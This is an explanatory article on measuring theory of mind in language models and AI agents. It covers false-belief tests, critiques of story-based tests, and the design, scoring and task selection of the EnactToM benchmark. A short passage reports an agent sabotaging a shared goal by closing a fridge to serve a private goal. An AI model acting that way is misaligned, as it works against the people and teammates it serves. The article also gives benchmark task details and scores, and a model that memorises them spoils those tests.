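# Measuring theory of mind in AI agents with task outcomes, belief questions and process traces

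## What it means to track another agent's beliefs

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, knowledge and aims to others and to use those attributions. The term comes from psychology, where Premack and Woodruff asked in 1978 whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. Developmental psychologists then asked the same question about children. More recently, computer scientists have asked it about large language models and about AI agents, which are programs that use such a model to take actions and exchange messages until a task is done. Theory of mind is useful to an agent that works with or against others, because what the others do next depends on what they believe, and some of those beliefs will be out of date.

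*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a scheduling example. Three colleagues, A, B and C, need to meet for an hour, as early as possible. In a group chat, they agree that everyone is free at 14:00, 15:00 and 16:00. Then B becomes unavailable at 14:00 and tells only A. C becomes unavailable at 15:00 and also tells only A. No one sends any other messages. Only 16:00 still works for everyone, but B would propose 15:00 and C would propose 14:00.

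Suppose that A is an AI agent that has to get all three into one meeting. C's belief that 14:00 is open is stale because it was true when C formed it but became false when B made a change that C missed. If A ignores this stale belief and simply turns up at 16:00, C will be alone in a room at 14:00. A's choice of whether to write to C is a belief-critical decision point, a moment when the best action changes if another agent's belief changes while the world stays the same. If C had already heard from B, the calendars would be the same, but C would arrive at 16:00 without a message from A.

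Working out what C believes starts with C's information access, meaning the events and messages that C has seen or received (here, the group chat and C's own change of plan). Yin and colleagues compute the belief in two steps. For an agent *a*, recorded events *e* and task rules *R*, they first find *H* = Access(*a*, *e*, *R*), the evidence that reached the agent. They then compute *b* = Update(*b*₀, *H*, *R*), which updates the agent's starting beliefs *b*₀ with that evidence. Under their rules, a belief persists until new evidence arrives. In their household tasks, direct observation overrides a conflicting message, and a search that finds nothing can change a belief to "unknown". The result is the reference belief, the belief an agent *should* hold given its access and the task's rules, and it serves as the answer key. This method assumes that people remember everything. A real C might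 have forgotten the chat, or guessed that B's afternoon was filling up.

C's view of the calendar is a first-order belief, a belief about the world. A second-order belief is about someone else's belief. C told A about 15:00 and has heard nothing about 14:00, so C will suppose, also wrongly, that A still thinks 14:00 is open.

### The false-belief test

Most tests of theory of mind use false beliefs because, when a belief is true, a correct prediction doesn't show whether the predictor considered the belief or only the facts. Daniel Dennett and others gave this reason in 1978, and *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) retells it. Suppose someone knows that the chocolate is in the basket, sees another person searching for food, and predicts that this person will look in the basket. The prediction is right, but it required no thought about anyone's mind, because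 the chocolate really is in the basket.

Wimmer and Perner turned this into an experiment in 1983. According to their abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page reprints, children aged three to nine watched a character put an object in one place and leave, then saw the object move to another place. They had to point to where the character would look on returning. None of the three- to four-year-olds got this right in both stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. The four- to six-year-olds had forgotten the object's first location in only about a fifth of their errors, so forgetting explains few of them. Later in the stories, the character wanted to mislead a rival or help a friend. A character who wrongly thinks the object is still in the first place will lie by sending the rival to the second place, where the object actually is. Children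 who had passed the first question worked this out 85% of the time.

The best-known version of the false-belief task is the Sally–Anne test of Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne moves it to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look. As controls, the experimenter then asks where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning. All 61 children answered both controls correctly. On the belief question, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed both trials, while 16 of 20 autistic children failed both. All 16 pointed to where the marble really was. The controls rule out poor memory and confusion about the scene, so the children's specific error was to answer with the marble's real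 location instead of where Sally believed it was. Asking where *Anne* thinks Sally will look makes this a second-order test.

An average over many questions can bury this kind of error. In the larger calendar tasks that Yin and colleagues built, each of five agents holds beliefs about five calendars of sixteen slots, which makes 400 entries in all. Two late changes reach some agents and not others. In the version with private messages, just six of the 400 entries end up stale. A program that copies the true calendars into everybody's head therefore scores 98.5%, with every stale entry wrong. (A comparison policy of this sort, which shows what score is reachable without any knowledge of others' beliefs, is a baseline.)

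A child who fails the test may still understand that beliefs can be false. As Bloom and German point out, the child also has to follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. Three-year-olds also fail a task that doesn't involve beliefs, in which they have to say where a marble is behind a screen while a replica in front of the screen shows it somewhere else. Bloom and German did think that a pass was informative, but passes by language models have proved hard to interpret.

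### The dispute over story questions

Early in 2023, Michal Kosinski gave text versions of these stories to language models. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from late 2022, solved 93% of them, which *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes as about the level of a nine-year-old. Kosinski argued that either the standard tests are valid and the models have theory of mind, or the models don't have it and psychologists need to re-examine their tests.

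Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two of Kosinski's stories and changed small details. In the first, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn with the label "chocolate" and reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave 99% probability to Sam's believing that the bag holds chocolate, which is correct. In the second, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 gave 98% to John's looking in the basket, also correct. Each of Ullman's changes removes the reason for the false belief. The answers barely moved:

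| Change to the story | What the character should believe | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | chocolate, 95% |
| Sam cannot read | no reason to think chocolate | chocolate, 98% |
| A trusted friend told Sam about the popcorn | popcorn | chocolate, 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | popcorn | chocolate, 87% |
| The cat's containers are see-through | second container | first container, 94% |
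| The cat sits *on* the containers, in plain view | box | basket, 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | box | basket, 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | box | basket, 99% |

The last row is the most damaging result because it changes nothing physical in the story. Anyone who keeps track of who did what can answer the question about Mark as easily as the one about John. A model trained on many Sally–Anne stories, in which the right answer is always where the object isn't, will answer that both men look in the basket. The failures were not uniform, though. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn" with 58% probability. An earlier draft of Ullman's paper had reported a failure there too, caused by a stray double space in the prompt.

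Ullman argues by analogy that eight failures can outweigh a high average. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then completely fails on 213 × 261, the sensible conclusion is that it memorised the small ones, not that it is 99% of the way to multiplying.

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, extended this critique to 15 models and six tasks. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. *ToMBench* (2024) explains that, applied to language models, the phrase means relying on spurious correlations instead of any real ability to read minds. Shapira and colleagues noticed that Kosinski's set held only false-belief stories, so a model could pass every one by always naming the wrong container. They added true-belief stories and more alterations like Ullman's, and accuracy fell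 on the altered stories. On a set of stories about social blunders, the best model did worse than a rule that always gives the most common answer.

Kosinski objected, in a passage quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), that Ullman had picked two of forty tasks and built eight true-belief scenarios from them. Kosinski's 2024 paper used forty new stories from a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis. GPT-4 did about as well on these as six-year-olds, according to Keller and Eisenmann's 2026 review in *Understanding Large Language Models*. The lower age reflects a stricter test, which also required correct answers on matched true-belief stories. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found that models often fail on transparent containers because they miss the step from "the bag is transparent"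 to "Sam knows what is in it". Keller and Eisenmann add that many of the errors disappear once the story spells that step out. The problem is therefore more a lack of common sense about bags than a failure to reason about beliefs. This explains the transparent-container failures well, but it does not explain the errors about Mark.

These results all concern models from 2022 and 2023 and should not be read as describing current ones. The closest recent evidence comes from Yin and colleagues, who did not rerun Ullman's stories but scored stale beliefs, those that were no longer true, separately. In October 2026 they gave models long household narratives and asked where each person thought each object was. Of 247 stale entries, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 233 right, GPT-6.1 Sol 218 and Claude Opus 5.5 158. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, got 22, though it usually did much better on beliefs that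 were still true. On the calendar stories, Claude Opus 5.5 reconstructed the beliefs of all 825 agents without an error. The best recent models therefore answer most questions of this kind correctly, but their accuracy still depends on the kind of story.

### From reading a story to taking part in it

In every test so far, the model reads the whole story, including the parts that a character missed. *Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) describes such a model as having "omniscient knowledge". The model's answer may reflect what the character believes, or just what the model itself has read.

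An agent in the middle of a task has less information than the reader of a story. It has seen only some of the events, and its own beliefs may be stale. Nobody asks it what C believes, so it has to notice by itself that C's belief matters. It can also *change* C's belief, which no reader can do for Sally, and correcting a stale belief is often the best response. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, warn for similar reasons that success on third-person stories may not carry over to second-person interaction, where facts that a narrator would supply may be missing.

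*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds these conditions into 300 tasks set in a simulated 3D home. Agents observe only part of the house and hold private facts that their partners lack. Some tasks also restrict agents to certain rooms or limit them to a few messages. In the paper's simplest illustration, agent A places a bowl on a table and agent B has to confirm it. B can confirm only what it has seen or heard, so the task requires both that the bowl is on the table and that B knows it is. If a third agent must verify that B knows, it has to reason about B's knowledge, which makes the task one level deeper. The limit on messages matters because an agent with unlimited messages could tell everyone everything without working out who is missing what.

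### Outcomes, belief probes and process traces

Researchers have three kinds of evidence about an agent in this position. The first is the outcome, which here is whether all three colleagues met at 16:00. An outcome reflects belief, decision and execution together, so it cannot show which of them went right. A might have succeeded without considering C at all, by announcing the only slot left on A's own list to the whole group.

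A belief probe is a question to the tested agent, A, about what another agent knows or believes, such as "What is the earliest time that C thinks is open?" It tests belief tracking on its own, but it also prompts A to consider C's view of the calendar, which A might otherwise have overlooked.

The process trace is the record of the agent's actions, messages, notes and written reasoning during the task. If A writes to C that B can no longer make 14:00, the trace shows A telling C a relevant fact that C didn't know. One such message is not enough to tell whether A worked out that C didn't know this or forwards everything it hears.

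### Literal and functional theory of mind

Belief questions and task outcomes can give conflicting results, and Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, named the two abilities involved. Literal theory of mind is correctly stating or predicting others' beliefs or actions when asked. Functional theory of mind is acting in a way that fits what others believe or will do. The formal version of the first is a prediction error, and that of the second is a shortfall in reward. The difference rarely comes up with people because we assume that someone who can predict a partner will use the prediction. Two-year-olds already act on what others know, without being asked about it. In a 1996 study by O'Neill that Bloom and German describe, children who wanted a toy from a high shelf named it and pointed to it more often if their parent had been absent when it was put there.

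Language models can predict another agent's actions without using those predictions to choose their own. Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that makes the same move every time. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, predicted the opponent's next move with 96.8% accuracy, but its own moves scored 0.97 points per round less than the best reply. Random play scores 1 point less.

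Newer models also show a gap between passing belief probes and completing tasks, though its size depends on the tasks. On the hard half of the *EnactToM* benchmark, seven models averaged 45.0% on belief probes, but none completed any task in all three attempts. Three successes in a row is a stricter standard than an average, but the gap is still large for GPT-5.4 when attempts are counted individually. It passed the probes 44.2% of the time and completed the task 3.3% of the time. On the standard half, the gap reversed for some models. Gemini Flash, for example, completed the task in 42.5% of its attempts but passed the probes in only 27.5%.

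Riemer and colleagues also found the reverse pattern in a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering. It played almost perfectly against the one-move opponents but predicted their moves correctly only 63.7% of the time. Against an opponent that adapted to its play, it did nearly as badly as Llama-2 had against one that never changed.

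## Building tasks that require knowing what others know

A team of agents can finish a shared household task without thinking about one another if each is good at physical steps such as moving plates. To measure theory of mind through action, a designer needs tasks that agents will usually fail if they ignore what their partners know, and must also rule out other causes of failure. This takes five steps: create an information gap, write rules for who observes what, derive reference beliefs from those rules, check that the task is solvable, and check that agents can't solve it while ignoring what others know. Juneja and colleagues followed all five steps for the 300 tasks of *EnactToM* and published enough detail for readers to judge how well each step worked.

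### Creating the information gap

In one of their tasks, a picture frame has to end up on cabinet 43, in the kitchen. Agent 0 knows this but can't enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows that the frame is on a stool in the closet but can't enter the closet. Agent 2 can enter both rooms but knows neither fact. Messages are scarce, so agent 0 should name the cabinet straight away, and agent 2 can then fetch the frame and put it there.

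The gap comes from private secrets, short statements that are each given to only one agent. The shared task description is vague ("reset the house for inspection"), and the secrets contain the details, such as which cabinet or room. All 300 tasks close some rooms to some agents and limit the number of messages, and 172 also restrict which partners agents can write to. A few tasks add more unusual obstacles, such as a switch that controls an object in another room. Half of the tasks are cooperative. In the other half, which Juneja and colleagues call mixed-motive, agents also have private goals.

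A secret may include what an agent knows, but not how to coordinate. For example, agent 0's secret can include the fact that cabinet 43 is the target, but not an instruction to pass this on to agent 2, because the task tests whether agent 0 can work that out. When Juneja and colleagues relaxed this rule, the average pass rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. In early versions, the secrets included instructions for the whole relay, and agents succeeded almost every time by following them.

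### Writing down who knows what

An AI coding agent writes each task, starting with the goal. The goal is a formula in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. Part of the formula describes the house, for example that a bowl is on a table. The rest uses the operator K to describe what agents know. K₀(φ) means that agent 0 knows the fact φ, which holds once agent 0 has seen φ or received it in a message. K can also be nested, so K₁(K₀(φ)) means that agent 1 knows that agent 0 knows φ. The number of nested K's is the nesting depth, which is two in this example.

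| Depth | Formula | Meaning, if φ is "the bowl is on the table" | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K₀(φ) | Agent 0 knows that the bowl is on the table | 112 |
| 2 | K₀(K₁(φ)) | Agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows it | 79 |
| 3 | K₀(K₁(K₂(φ))) | Agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows it | 109 |

Depth is one higher than the order of belief. At depth 2, for example, agent 0 needs a belief about what agent 1 knows about the bowl, which is a first-order belief. Juneja and colleagues stopped at depth 3 because people also struggle beyond it.

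Extra moves in the planning problem encode the rules for who can learn what. Suppose the goal is that the bowl is on the table, a cabinet is open, and agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows the bowl is on the table, written K₀(K₁(bowl on table)). Agent 1 is in the room with the bowl and can send agent 0 two messages. Software first turns each knowledge claim into an ordinary yes-or-no fact, such as "agent 1 knows that the bowl is on the table". It then adds an *observe* move, which makes this fact true if the bowl is on the table and agent 1 is in the room, and *inform* moves, each of which passes on a piece of knowledge and uses up one message. A planner called Fast Downward then searches for a sequence of moves that reaches the goal. In one valid plan, agent 1 puts the bowl on the table, observes it there, and uses one message to tell agent 0 where the bowl is and the other to tell agent 0 that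 it knows this, while another agent opens the cabinet. The technique is older than language-model agents. *What you get is what you see* (2019) describes how Muise and colleagues turned problems about nested beliefs into classical planning problems.

These rules also give the reference beliefs. Each K formula in the goal becomes a belief probe, such as a request to predict what agent 2 would report about whether cabinet 31 is open.

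The rules simplify knowledge in two ways. Agent 1 must send a second message to say that it knows about the bowl, though most people would gather that from the first. As a result, the planner may reject tasks that a sensible team could finish. More seriously, moves can add knowledge but never remove it. If agent 1 sees the bowl and someone then takes it away, the rules still count agent 1 as knowing where it is. The method therefore handles facts that a partner never learned, like the right cabinet for the frame, better than it handles outdated beliefs.

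### Checking that the task is solvable

A valid plan proves that the task is possible for someone who can see everything. The planner has access to all the secrets, so it can move the frame to cabinet 43 even if no agent has learned that cabinet 43 is the target.

The coding agent therefore also tests each candidate task on a team of models with all secrets revealed to every agent. If the team still fails, the cause isn't missing information but some other obstacle, perhaps an object out of reach or a step that the models can't carry out, and the coding agent has to revise or drop the task. When Juneja and colleagues removed this screen, the models failed 51% of the generated tasks even with full information, so about half of the benchmark would have measured these other obstacles. A better model might have solved some of these tasks.

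A task that a team passes with the secrets revealed may still be impossible with the secrets kept. If agent 0 could not reach anyone who could use its information, a team with full information would still succeed, because nobody would need to be told. The planner could also miss this problem, unless the goal included a K formula about the cabinet. The strongest evidence that a task is possible is a team finishing it under the real restrictions. DeepSeek-v3.2 finished 22.5% of the tasks in the hard half of the benchmark at least once, so those tasks are possible.

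The screen also leaves some room for ordinary unreliability. A team that finishes a task 60% of the time with every secret revealed will often pass the screen, yet it would succeed three times in a row only about 22% of the time, however well it kept track of its partners. And revealing the secrets removes the need to search and to send messages, as well as the need to think about partners. (The supplied-belief controls of Yin and colleagues are narrower, because they give an agent only the correct beliefs of others.)

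### Checking that ignoring others doesn't work

Better teamwork does not necessarily show theory of mind. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) had a robot and a simulated human work together, without sending messages, on 1,000 household tasks from PARTNR, an existing collaboration benchmark. The researchers varied whether an agent could see its partner's actions, whether the two pooled their knowledge of objects when they were in the same room, and whether an agent had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. Seeing the partner reduced wasted effort for all four models, and pooling knowledge cut the time taken by up to 25%. Having to predict the partner's next action lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, even though the agents then mentioned their partner far more often. The gains came from reacting to what was in view,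 which requires very little reasoning about what the other agent knows.

*EnactToM* has several defences against this. The coding agent is instructed to delete every message from a working solution, and the task fails the test if the agents could still reach all the physical goals. It is also instructed to check whether the agent who is supposed to learn a fact could just walk into the room and look. Two language models, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.2, then score each task on eight criteria, including whether every agent is necessary, and both have to approve it. Without these judges, between 50% and 90% of tasks failed later quality checks. Juneja and colleagues also checked 50 tasks by hand and found that in 49 of them, the outermost agent in the K formula could not see the fact for itself and had to rely on messages.

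A task can require messages without requiring an agent to model its partner. In the picture-frame task, an agent 0 that blindly sent its secrets on the first turn would have done better than the one Juneja and colleagues observed. The judges, two language models, are instructed to mark down tasks that only require passing on a fact, but this works only if they detect such tasks.

The scoring rule is a larger problem. A task counts as solved when the *physical* part of the goal is true at the end, and the K formulas serve only as probes. A team can therefore complete a depth-3 task while every K formula is false. The check of 50 tasks does not rule this out, because it covered whether the K formulas required communication, not whether the physical goals did. The scoring rule may be why models did badly at every depth, including depth 1, instead of getting steadily worse as the nesting deepened.

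### Three successes in a row

Juneja and colleagues ran each task three times and put most weight on Pass^3, the share of tasks on which all three runs succeed. They reason that one success in three may be luck. Repeated runs improve on common practice; *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes papers on agents for relying too often on a single run.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* to measure whether customer-service agents treat the same request the same way each time. It is the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for that task is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the fraction of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. With three runs and *k* = 3, this is 1 if every run succeeded and 0 otherwise. The better-known pass@k requires only one success among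 the *k* attempts.

Pass^3 counts a task as solved only if all three runs succeed, so any unreliable agent scores low on it. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives the formula pass^k = *p*^k for independent runs and equally hard tasks, where *p* is the single-run success rate. Under those assumptions, an agent that succeeds 40% of the time would have a Pass^3 of 0.4³ = 0.064, or about 6%, so a drop of that size needs no special explanation.

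Some tasks are harder than others, which raises Pass^3 above what the formula predicts. At the extreme, an agent that always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest has a Pass^3 of 40%. On the standard half of *EnactToM*, Gemini-Flash succeeded in 42.5% of single runs. The formula predicts a Pass^3 of 7.7%, but the actual figure was 22.5%, so it could do some tasks fairly dependably. The difference was greater in the retail tasks of Yao and colleagues. GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time, which predicts roughly 2% for eight successes in a row, but the actual figure was just under 25%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends using this difference as a diagnostic, since a large difference means that the runs share something, such as the difficulty of the task.

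### The headline result

The headline comparison for the hard half is 0.0% on the tasks for all seven models against an average of 45.0% on the belief probes. The task figure is Pass^3, which requires three successes, while the probe figure is single-run accuracy. When both are averaged over single runs, the models score 5.2% on the tasks and 45.0% on the probes. When both require three successes, the scores are 0.0% and 16.4%. The gap is large in both cases, though the second is smaller than the headline gap.

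The single-run results for both halves are below, in percent. A star marks a model with some missing runs, which Juneja and colleagues counted as failures.

| Model | Standard: action | Standard: probes | Hard: action | Hard: probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| O3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
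| Kimi-K2.5* | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini* | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2* | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| Average | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

Each half of the benchmark has 150 tasks, but these results can't come from all 150, because Gemini-Flash's Pass^3 of 22.5% on the standard half would then equal 33.75 tasks. All the figures and the published margins of error fit 40 tasks per half (22 cooperative and 18 mixed-motive) with three runs each, so the headline result is based on 40 hard tasks.

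*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that observing no successes does not establish that the true probability is zero. With only 40 tasks, a model that could succeed three times in a row on 7% of such tasks would still score zero about one time in twenty. The zero also adds little to the single-run rates, which were already so low that three successes in a row would have been surprising. The seven models succeeded in 44 of 840 attempts at hard tasks. Juneja and colleagues are right that nothing here was reproducible, because a model completed the same task in two of three attempts only twice, which is about what independent attempts with a 5% chance of success would produce.

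The claim that models can report beliefs but can't act on them is shakier, because the overall gap between answering and acting appears only on the hard half. On the standard half, the two averages are almost identical, and both Gemini models did clearly better at acting than at answering. For the four models with complete runs, average task success fell from 27.9% on the standard half to 4.8% on the hard half, while accuracy on the belief questions rose from 26.7% to 50.6%. So about half of the gap exists because the models found the questions on the hard tasks easier. The hard tasks were selected by whether models completed them, and nothing kept the questions equally difficult.

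A model can act better than it answers partly because the scoring rule allows it to succeed without making any K formula true. The answer format is also strict, since each answer must use the exact name of a relation and list the objects in the right order. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 0.0% on the standard probes and 36.7% on the hard ones, more likely because of missing runs or badly formatted answers than because it understood other agents' knowledge better on the hard ones. In an earlier version of the benchmark, EmToM, however, all ten models did better on probes than on tasks in both halves, including Gemini-Flash, which scored 34.0% on probes and 20.7% on tasks in the standard half. Whether models do better on probes or tasks in the standard half seems to depend on the version.

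The timing of the probes also matters, because they come only at the end of an episode. In the picture-frame task, agent 0 spent 15 turns on other jobs. Meanwhile, agent 1 guessed that the target was cabinet 40 and told agent 2 to use it, and agent 2 put the frame there on turn 10. Agent 0 told agent 2 about cabinet 43 on turn 16, too late to fix the mistake. By the end, agent 2 could correctly report what agent 0 knew about the cabinet, but it could not have done so when it put the frame down. An agent can therefore pass the probe and fail the task because it learned something too late, rather than because it failed to use a belief it already held.

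### Selecting tasks that models fail

The generation process is designed to produce hard tasks. The coding agent is given existing tasks as examples when it writes a new one. For the standard half, 80% of these examples were tasks that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed, and for the hard half, 90% were. Juneja and colleagues also describe a stricter filter in their appendix, which keeps a task only if the target model succeeds with all secrets revealed but fails with its normal, partial information. The whole process took about 13 attempts for each task kept. A low score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence of how often the same models would fail at household coordination in general.

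Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of selection in language tests in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They took four standard datasets and removed the examples that a chosen model found easy, repeating this with 18 different models. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with a strong model. Models built on the same base as the filtering model lost the most, and the rankings became unstable. The filtering also left a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators had disagreed about the right answer.

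Some of this is visible in *EnactToM*. DeepSeek-v3.2 came last at completing standard tasks and first at completing hard ones, with only 3 and 10 successes in 120 attempts, so the ranking on the hard half means very little. There is no sign, however, that the selection mainly hurt the models whose failures guided it. Success rates fell furthest for the two Gemini models, which were not used to choose the examples. This counts in the benchmark's favour because it means the difficulty is not specific to the three models used for selection.

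The finding about disputed examples is more worrying, because every model fails a flawed task. Suppose that 5% of candidate tasks are impossible under the real restrictions, and that a model fails 20% of the sound ones. If a designer keeps only the tasks the model fails, about 21% of them will be impossible. If the model improves until it fails only 5% of the sound tasks, that share rises to just over half. If designers keep rebuilding a benchmark from failures, the share of impossible tasks will therefore grow as models improve, unless another check removes them. The run with all secrets revealed removes many, but not those whose only flaw is that the necessary information can't reach the agent that needs it.

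Luck creates a similar problem, since a task that a model usually solves can enter the pool after one bad run. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) addresses the opposite case, in which the top model on a leaderboard owes part of its score to chance. Choosing the winner on one half of the tasks and scoring it on the other half removes the bias. For a benchmark built from failures, the equivalent is to choose tasks with one set of runs and report results only from new runs. Even then, the score describes only the selected tasks. This qualification is easy to overlook. For example, *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) cites the 0% on the hard half as evidence that models can report beliefs and still fail, without mentioning how the tasks were chosen.

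### The audit of failures

Juneja and colleagues reviewed 40 failed episodes and traced 37 (93%) to problems with coordination over knowledge. In 7 cases, an agent held back a fact until its partner had already acted on a wrong guess, as agent 0 did with the cabinet. In 8, an agent did something physical, such as opening a fridge, but didn't make sure that the teammate who needed to know about it found out. In 4, agents wasted their limited messages on the wrong recipient or on trivia. The other failures, which have no separate counts, involved asking a partner to act in a room it couldn't enter or mishandling private goals.

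The examples are convincing as descriptions of bad teamwork. In one, only agent 3 knew which table a glass belonged on, and it could write only to agent 1. It tried to tell agent 0, but the system blocked the message and explained who agent 3 could write to. Agent 3 then sent agent 1 a less important fact about a chest of drawers, tried agent 0 again, and never told agent 1 about the table.

The 93% figure is less informative than the examples. If a filter keeps only tasks that models complete with full information and fail with partial information, most failures must involve missing information, whatever the models are like. The figure also predates the results in the table, since the same counts already appeared on the page for EmToM.

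Some of the categories include failures that need not come from misjudging what others know. In one mixed-motive task, the shared goal was to have the fridge open, but agent 1's private goal was to have it closed. Agent 1 announced that it would close the fridge and then did so. Juneja and colleagues call this sabotage and attribute it to a failure to foresee how the teammates would react. But agent 1 had conflicting instructions, and it could have chosen to follow one of them even if it understood perfectly what everyone else knew.

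A stricter way of sorting failures gives a much lower count, at least for other kinds of agents. Ishfaq and Melo examined 242 failed runs of existing multi-agent systems, all already labelled as misalignment between agents and most from a system for writing software. They accepted a run only if a partner had an identifiable role, belief, intention or state of knowledge, another agent acted without taking it into account, the record showed what a better action would have been, and they could write a clear question and answer about it. Only 39 runs met all four conditions. Two people independently sorted a trial set of 18 runs and agreed on 17. Those systems had no information gap built into their tasks, so the share should be higher in *EnactToM*. However, Juneja and colleagues give no comparable measure of agreement for their 37 out of 40.

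## Finding the decisions that depend on another agent's belief

For most of a task, an agent can do the right thing without considering what its partner believes. For example, a dirty plate needs washing whatever the partner believes. Even in tasks about beliefs, the decisions that depend on them can be rare. In the scheduling tasks of Yin and colleagues, the best plan for the true calendars was also the best plan under a person's own beliefs in all but 19 of 485 cases. A score that averages over everything an agent does will therefore mostly reflect other skills. To measure theory of mind, a researcher first has to find the belief-critical decision points, where the right action depends on what the partner believes.

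### Solving the task under each belief

Let *w* be the state of the world and *b* the partner's belief. Let Q(*a*, *w*, *b*) be the expected total payoff if the agent takes action *a* and the partner, starting from belief *b*, then does what seems best to it. A decision point is belief-critical if the partner might hold either of two beliefs, *b*₁ or *b*₂, and no single action maximizes both Q(*a*, *w*, *b*₁) and Q(*a*, *w*, *b*₂).

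To find decisions that depend on a partner's belief, a designer stops the task at a decision, holds the state of the world fixed, and lists the beliefs the partner could hold given what it may have seen. For each belief, the designer works out how the partner would respond to each of the agent's possible actions and adds up the payoff through the end of the task. In a small task, a planner can do this exactly. If the partner is a language model, the designer has to run each combination of belief and action many times and average the payoffs.

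This check often shows that a decision is not critical. In the calendar example, A must decide whether to write to C. If messages are neither limited nor penalized, A can write every time. The choice therefore depends on C only when there is a limit or penalty, such as the message limits of Juneja and colleagues. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) describes a game of putting objects into bins in which sharing a fact uses one of 30 to 40 actions. Sharing a fact that the partner has already heard counts as an error.

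The definition also covers points where the wrong action lowers the payoff only slightly, so the designer also needs to know the size of the loss. The loss is the payoff of the best action under the partner's actual belief, minus the payoff of the action that would have been best under the other belief. If it is tiny, ignoring the partner barely lowers an agent's payoff, and a sensible agent may not bother to think about the partner. Small losses also take many simulation runs to detect. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 2 points from run to run, detecting a loss of 4 points takes about four runs of each action, but detecting a loss of 0.2 points takes about 1,600 runs of each (for a 5% error rate and 80% power).

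### To tell or to stay silent

Suppose an agent knows that a tool has moved and can tell its partner, for a penalty of 1. A partner who doesn't know will go to the old place first, and that wasted trip has a penalty of 5. In half the cases, the partner already knows.

| Policy | Partner knows | Partner doesn't know | Average | Cases right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always tell | −1 | −1 | −1 | 50% | 0% |
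| Never tell | 0 | −5 | −2.5 | 50% | 0% |
| Toss a coin | −0.5 | −3 | −1.75 | 50% | 25% |
| Track the partner perfectly | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 100% | 100% |

Let *p* be the probability that the partner doesn't know. Telling always carries a penalty of 1, while silence carries an average penalty of 5*p*, so telling is right when *p* is greater than 1/5. An agent that is 70% sure that its partner knows should still speak up, because *p* is 0.3. An unnecessary message therefore doesn't prove that the agent misjudged its partner, since the agent may have been right to be unsure. A designer who wants to count such messages as errors has to give the agent enough evidence to put *p* clearly below 1/5.

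The agent could also ask its partner first. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes that agents decide whether to question a user by weighing the expected improvement in the final action against the penalty for asking. Here, an agent with no evidence about its partner does best by always telling, which averages −1. Knowing what the partner knows would raise the average to −0.5, so asking makes sense only if the penalty is less than 0.5.

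The value of tracking the partner depends on how often partners are uninformed. It is greatest when one partner in five is uninformed (*p* = 1/5), where both fixed policies average −1 and perfect tracking averages −0.2. When nine in ten are uninformed, always telling averages within 0.1 of perfect tracking, so a good payoff is almost no evidence of theory of mind.

Scoring the cases separately has a similar problem, because an agent gets half of them right by always speaking or always staying silent. Building the cases in matched pairs and scoring each pair together solves this. The tool, the house and the move stay the same within a pair, and only the partner's knowledge changes. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it tells the uninformed partner and stays silent with the informed one, so both fixed policies score zero. The pair score has to be recorded directly, because an agent that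 gets 75% of the cases right may have anywhere from 50% to 75% of the pairs right.

The two halves of a pair also must not differ in any other way that reveals the answer. If every uninformed partner is out of the room and every informed partner is in it, an agent can get all the pairs right by telling whichever partner is out of the room.

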